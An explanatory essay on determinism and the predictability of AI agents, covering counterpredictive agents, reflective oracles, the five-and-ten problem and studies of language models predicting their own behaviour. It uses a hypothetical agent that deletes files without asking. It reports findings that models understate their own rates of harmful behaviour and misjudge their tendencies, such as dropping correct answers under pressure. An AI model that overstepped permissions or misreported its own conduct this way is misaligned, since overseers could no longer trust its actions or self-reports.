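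The best evidence about trained networks comes from attempts to analyse them, and it is discouraging. The Alignment Research Center's researchers have not yet managed to analyse a network with 432 parameters, and language models often have billions. This doesn't show that the task is impossible, but for now developers have to rely mostly on sampling and on forecasts from samples. These methods estimate how often a model behaves in a certain way under some distribution of prompts, but don't establish what it would do on the worst prompt.

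None of these difficulties shows that a deterministic agent acts by chance. If an action were a matter of chance whenever people couldn't predict it, a developer could remove the chance by buying a faster computer, without changing the agent. An incompatibilist can therefore accept every result about computational hardness and still say that the chance of each action is 0 or 1.

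## Whether an agent's actions can be predicted when the agent learns the prediction

An engineer who has a copy of a deterministic agent, its inputs and enough computing power can predict the agent's next action, as long as the agent doesn't learn the prediction. If she has to tell the agent, she may fail however fast her computer is. Suppose the agent can either delete a file or ask first, and its program reads her prediction and does the opposite. Any prediction she announces to it will then be wrong, even though the program is short and deterministic.

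### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, and call a device like this agent "counterpredictive". Popper argued in 1950 that even in classical physics a machine can't fully predict its own future. Donald MacKay argued from 1960 onwards that a person's choice is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it. He reached this conclusion by counting a prediction as true only if it would stay true when she heard and believed it. In 1965 Michael Scriven described people who set out to defy predictions, and concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable.

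Rummens and Cuypers (2009) reduce the paradox to a few equations in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. Let *P* be the announced action and *A* the action the agent then takes, with 0 for asking and 1 for deleting. The prediction is correct if *P* = *A*, but the agent's program ensures that *A* = 1 − *P*. Both equations can hold only if *P* = 1 − *P*, which is false whether *P* is 0 or 1.

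More knowledge doesn't help the predictor announce a correct prediction. Suppose she announces "ask" whenever she finds no consistent answer. She and anyone else who knows this can work out that the agent will delete the file. But if she announced "delete" instead, the agent would ask.

Several philosophers treated the paradox as a question of whether the agent or the predictor calculates faster. In Scriven's version, nobody tells the agent the prediction. The agent works it out from the same information as the predictor, so their relative speed seems to matter. Rummens and Cuypers avoid this issue by requiring the predictor to announce her prediction at a fixed time before the action, which leaves the agent time to react.

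All of this is compatible with determinism. The initial state and the laws fix both the announcement and the action, and an observer outside the universe could infer both, because her prediction would have no effects inside it. Rummens and Cuypers call this external predictability, and say that determinism implies it. Determinism doesn't imply embedded predictability, which requires a predictor inside the universe, where the announcement has effects. They argue that Scriven confused the two. He had shown only that the predictor can't correctly announce the action, but he inferred that the available information doesn't imply the action. A second engineer who hears the announcement and keeps quiet can easily predict the action.

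A prediction can be correct even if the agent learns it and responds to it. Suppose an agent can either ask or delete. It can respond to an announced prediction in four ways: always ask, always delete, do what was predicted, or do the opposite. Only the last leaves no correct announcement. When there are many options, at least one announcement is correct under about 63% of all possible response rules. Rummens and Cuypers expect that there will generally be no correct prediction when an action depends on the prediction of it, which seems too pessimistic.

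Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, adds a reason from physics. The effects of distant events, such as starlight that has not yet entered the solar system, may reach the agent before it acts, and nobody near the agent can detect them in advance because nothing travels faster than light. So no one inside the universe has information that strictly guarantees a future action while there is still time to announce it.

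In practice, such distant events hardly ever affect a program that tidies a disk, so the engineer can ignore them, just as an astronomer predicting Jupiter's position can ignore her computer's gravity. But the engineer can't ignore her own announcement of the prediction, because it is one of the main causes of the program's action. Ismael also argues that the prediction fails because every way of calculating the action depends on the prediction itself. Milder cases are common. For example, election forecasts affect who votes, and investors trade on one another's forecasts. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, finds the existing solutions to the paradox inadequate, but this dispute is about how to explain the predictor's failure, and determinism can be true whichever side is right.

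### Announcing a probability

The predictor might try announcing a probability instead. Suppose the agent deletes the file if the announced probability of deletion, *q*, is below one half, and asks otherwise. The actual probability of deletion is then

$$f(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q < 1/2 \\ 0 & \text{if } q \ge 1/2 \end{cases}$$

No value of *q* equals *f(q)*. The least inaccurate announcement is 0.5, after which the agent is certain to ask.

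The predictor can hide this failure over many runs. If she announces 0.49 in 495 of 1,000 runs and 0.5 in the other 505, the agent deletes in exactly 495 runs. Her announcements add up to 495.05, close to the number of deletions, so they are almost perfectly calibrated in Höltgen's sense. But the agent deletes in every run where she announces 0.49.

The sudden jump at one half causes the problem. Announcing a prediction to a language model adds text to its prompt and so changes the configuration, but the probabilities may change only gradually. Suppose the file-deleting agent runs at temperature 1 and becomes more cautious as the announced probability *q* rises, so that the score for asking exceeds the score for deleting by 1 + 2*q*. With no announcement, the difference is 1 and the agent deletes with probability 0.269. If the developer announces 0.269, the probability falls to 0.177, so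 the announcement is wrong. If she announces 0.198, the announcement is correct, because the agent then deletes with probability 0.198. At least one announcement is correct whenever the actual probability depends continuously on the announced one, because a continuous curve from the left side of the square to the right must cross the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal.

A developer can also correctly announce a rate for a group of deterministic agents. Suppose 1,000 greedy copies have thresholds spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and each copy deletes if the announced rate is below its threshold. If she announces 50%, 500 copies delete, so her announcement is correct even though every copy can be given the rate and none acts by chance.

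### An oracle that answers at random

The same problem arises in game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices would be consistent, because the loser would foresee the loss and switch.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, restore consistency with an oracle, an idealised device that programs can consult. A program submits another program *M* and a number *p*, and the oracle *O* answers 1 if *M* returns 1 with a probability above *p*, and 0 if the probability is below *p*:

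$$\Pr(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(O(M,p) = 1) = 1$$

$$\Pr(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(O(M,p) = 0) = 1$$

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer and may randomize between them. *M* may query the oracle, even about *M*.

The counterpredictive agent returns 1 when it deletes. It asks the oracle whether its own probability of returning 1 is above *p* = 1/2, then deletes if the answer is 0 and asks permission if the answer is 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *r*, the agent deletes with probability 1 − *r*. This probability can't be above one half, because the oracle would then always answer 1 and the agent would never delete. It can't be below one half either, because the oracle would then always answer 0 and the agent would always delete. It must therefore be exactly one half, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability one half. With a threshold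 of 0.269 instead, the oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.731, and the agent would delete with probability 0.269.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs. They also show that players who use it to choose their best action reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads with probability one half.

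Under this solution, an agent that relies on the oracle's answers is no longer deterministic, because the answers at the threshold are random and independent of each other. If a pseudo-random generator supplied them, the agent's probability of deletion given the seed would be 0 or 1, and the oracle would be wrong every time for that configuration. The solution also requires the oracle to give only yes-or-no answers, because an agent told the number 0.5 could still respond by asking.

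No ordinary program can serve as a full reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) develops strategies that are limit-computable. A program can approach such strategies by revising its answers until they stop changing, though it cannot detect when they have stopped.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may also predict its own action while deciding what to do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey the difficulties of agents that belong to the world they reason about. One difficulty concerns certainty. Suppose an agent compares its options by the expected value *U* of the outcome, given each action *a*:

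$$E[U \mid A = a] = \frac{\sum_u u \,\Pr(U = u,\, A = a)}{\Pr(A = a)}$$

If the agent is already certain that it will ask, it gives deleting a probability of 0. The formula for the value of deleting then divides by 0, so the agent has no value to compare with that of asking.

The five-and-ten problem is a logical version of this. An agent can take either $5 or $10, and it knows both its own program and the program that pays out the money. It searches for proofs of what each action would yield and takes the one that yields more. Let *S* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

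In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. The false-looking statement *S* can therefore be true, and the agent can reach it in these steps:

1. If the agent finds a proof of *S*, its program makes it take the five.
2. If it takes the five, it gets $5, so the first half of *S* is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten.
3. So if *S* has a proof, *S* is true. The agent can prove this by examining its own program.
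4. By Löb's theorem, *S* then has a proof.
5. The agent finds this proof and takes the five.

An essay in Inference explains the theorem, which Martin Löb proved to answer a question from the logician Leon Henkin. In a theory of arithmetic, one can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true" only for sentences *S* that are themselves provable in that theory. This is surprising because everything provable from sound axioms is true, so one might expect to be able to prove the statement for every sentence.

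The proof of *S* is valid, but it is called spurious because it misleads the agent about the ten. *S* is true only because the agent relied on it.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* doubts whether the argument is valid, and step 1 needs an extra assumption. The agent can also easily prove that taking the ten yields $10. If it finds this proof first and acts on it, *S* is false and, if the axioms are sound, has no proof. The outcome therefore depends on the order in which the agent searches for proofs. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that an agent will probably find the right proof first in simple cases, but that a spurious one becomes more likely as the agent's surroundings become more complicated.

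### Keeping the other action open

One remedy is for the agent to explore, for example by picking a note at random in 1% of its decisions. It then takes the ten with a probability of at least 0.005, so the expected value of taking the ten is defined and equals $10. The agent also can't prove *S*, because the random step might lead it to take the ten and receive $10. But if the file-deleting agent explored this way, it would delete at least 5,000 files in a million without asking. And if the agent could calculate its own random draws in advance, it would again be certain of what it will do.

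Another remedy is to have the agent disregard proofs about its own choice. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* evaluate each action by substituting it for the output of their decision in a model of the world. Substituting "five" gives $5 and substituting "ten" gives $10, so the agent takes the ten. If the world also contains a copy of the agent or someone's prediction of it, the developer must decide whether substituting an action should also change what the copy does or what the predictor expects.

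In a more aggressive version, the agent is counterpredictive towards its own proofs, because it takes any action that it proves it won't take. If it proved *S*, it could combine *S* with the easy proof that taking the ten yields $10. Since it can't receive both $0 and $10, it would have proved that it won't take the ten, and its program would make it take the ten. That would make the proved statement false, so if the axioms are sound, there is no proof of *S*.

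The third remedy is logical uncertainty. Until the agent has finished calculating what its program will do, it has credences between 0 and 1 about the result, as a logical inductor does about digits it hasn't computed yet. All the expected values are then defined, but they can be badly wrong. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.001 that it will take the ten, made up of 0.0002 for getting $10 and 0.0008 for getting nothing. The expected value of taking the ten is then $2, so the agent takes the five and never discovers its mistake. Such errors can persist even in a logical inductor if the credences shrink so fast that no trader can make unlimited profits by correcting them. The agent may therefore still need to explore.

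With this remedy, a deterministic agent has a credence strictly between 0 and 1 about its own action. This credence gives no reason to think the action is a matter of chance, just as an engineer's uncertainty about a program she hasn't run gives no reason to think its output is.

### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

Some philosophers deny that an agent can have such credences while it is deliberating. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* defends the thesis that nobody can coherently deliberate about what to do while predicting what she will do. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002) summarises an argument for this thesis that Levi shares with Wolfgang Spohn. The argument is that if a credence is a rate at which someone is willing to bet, a deliberating agent has no credence about its own options, because it can choose the option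 that wins the bet.

Suppose asking is worth $5 to an agent and deleting the file is worth $4. A ticket that pays $1 if the agent deletes is not worth buying at any price, because the payout only makes up for what the agent loses by deleting. But the agent should buy a ticket that pays $10 at any price below $9, then delete the file and collect. Its betting rate on deletion is therefore 0 for the small ticket and 0.9 for the large one. Both rates reflect what the agent stands to gain, not how strongly it expects to delete. Levi and Spohn add that an agent has no use for credences about its own choice, since it can work out whether an option is best without knowing how probable it is to choose it.

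James Joyce replies in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) that Levi's arguments depend on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Joyce thinks beliefs about one's own acts are essential to agency, although they play no part in justifying the choice. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also rejects the betting argument, along with several others, and suggests many theoretical uses for credences about one's own acts. The critics seem to be right about the betting argument, because an agent can have a credence about its own act even if offering it a bet would change that credence.

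Whether an artificial agent assigns probabilities to its own actions while choosing between them depends partly on its design. A developer can write a program that stores a probability of 0.4 for deleting while it compares its options. A program that compares options by conditional expectations needs a probability above 0 for each one, but a program that substitutes each action into a model of the world doesn't need these probabilities. This fits Joyce's point that causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would cause, doesn't require agents to predict their own acts.

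Ismael takes a position between these two. If someone asks a device what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct. She regards a decision as a similar self-fulfilling prediction, so an agent can decide either way without being wrong about what it decides. The agent can then use the decision as evidence for its other predictions, but earlier evidence doesn't dictate the decision.

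*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim, weaker than Levi's, that we can't always predict what a free agent will do, even if we know everything about it and it makes no random choices. The counterpredictive agent shows how this could be true when the prediction is announced, but that agent is just a few lines of deterministic code, so it hardly counts as free.

### Language models that predict their own behaviour

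*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict their own outputs. In one task, models had to predict the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in their answer to a prompt, without writing out any reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted their own outputs better than other models could (*p* = 0.021).

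Predicting a rate of behaviour seems to be much harder. *Strangers to Themselves* asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared their answers with their measured rates in nine evaluations. The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better still, with a correlation of 0.35. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

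The two studies are compatible, because predicting one output and predicting a rate across situations appear to be separate skills. In *Strangers to Themselves*, training Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of its next response raised its accuracy from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reported rates only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. A developer who wants to know how often her agent deletes files without asking would therefore do better to measure the rate than to ask the agent.

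Accurate self-prediction doesn't imply that a model inspects its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the objection that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that every model is most similar to itself.

In these tests, a model doesn't see its prediction when researchers measure its behaviour, so it can't act against the prediction. Training on predictions can still change the behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* trained four models on records of their own answers to yes-or-no questions, to predict how much more readily they would endorse a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" rather than "no". For Llama, the correlation between prediction and behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93, but the training also shifted the tendency itself by 0.269, compared with 0.051 for Gemma. The paper concludes that the trained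 Llama was partly describing itself as it was before training.

The researchers call this a fixed-point problem. As with an announced probability, the record a model learns is accurate only if the model still behaves as the record describes after learning it. They trained each model for only one round, so nobody yet knows whether more rounds would make Llama's behaviour and its record match.
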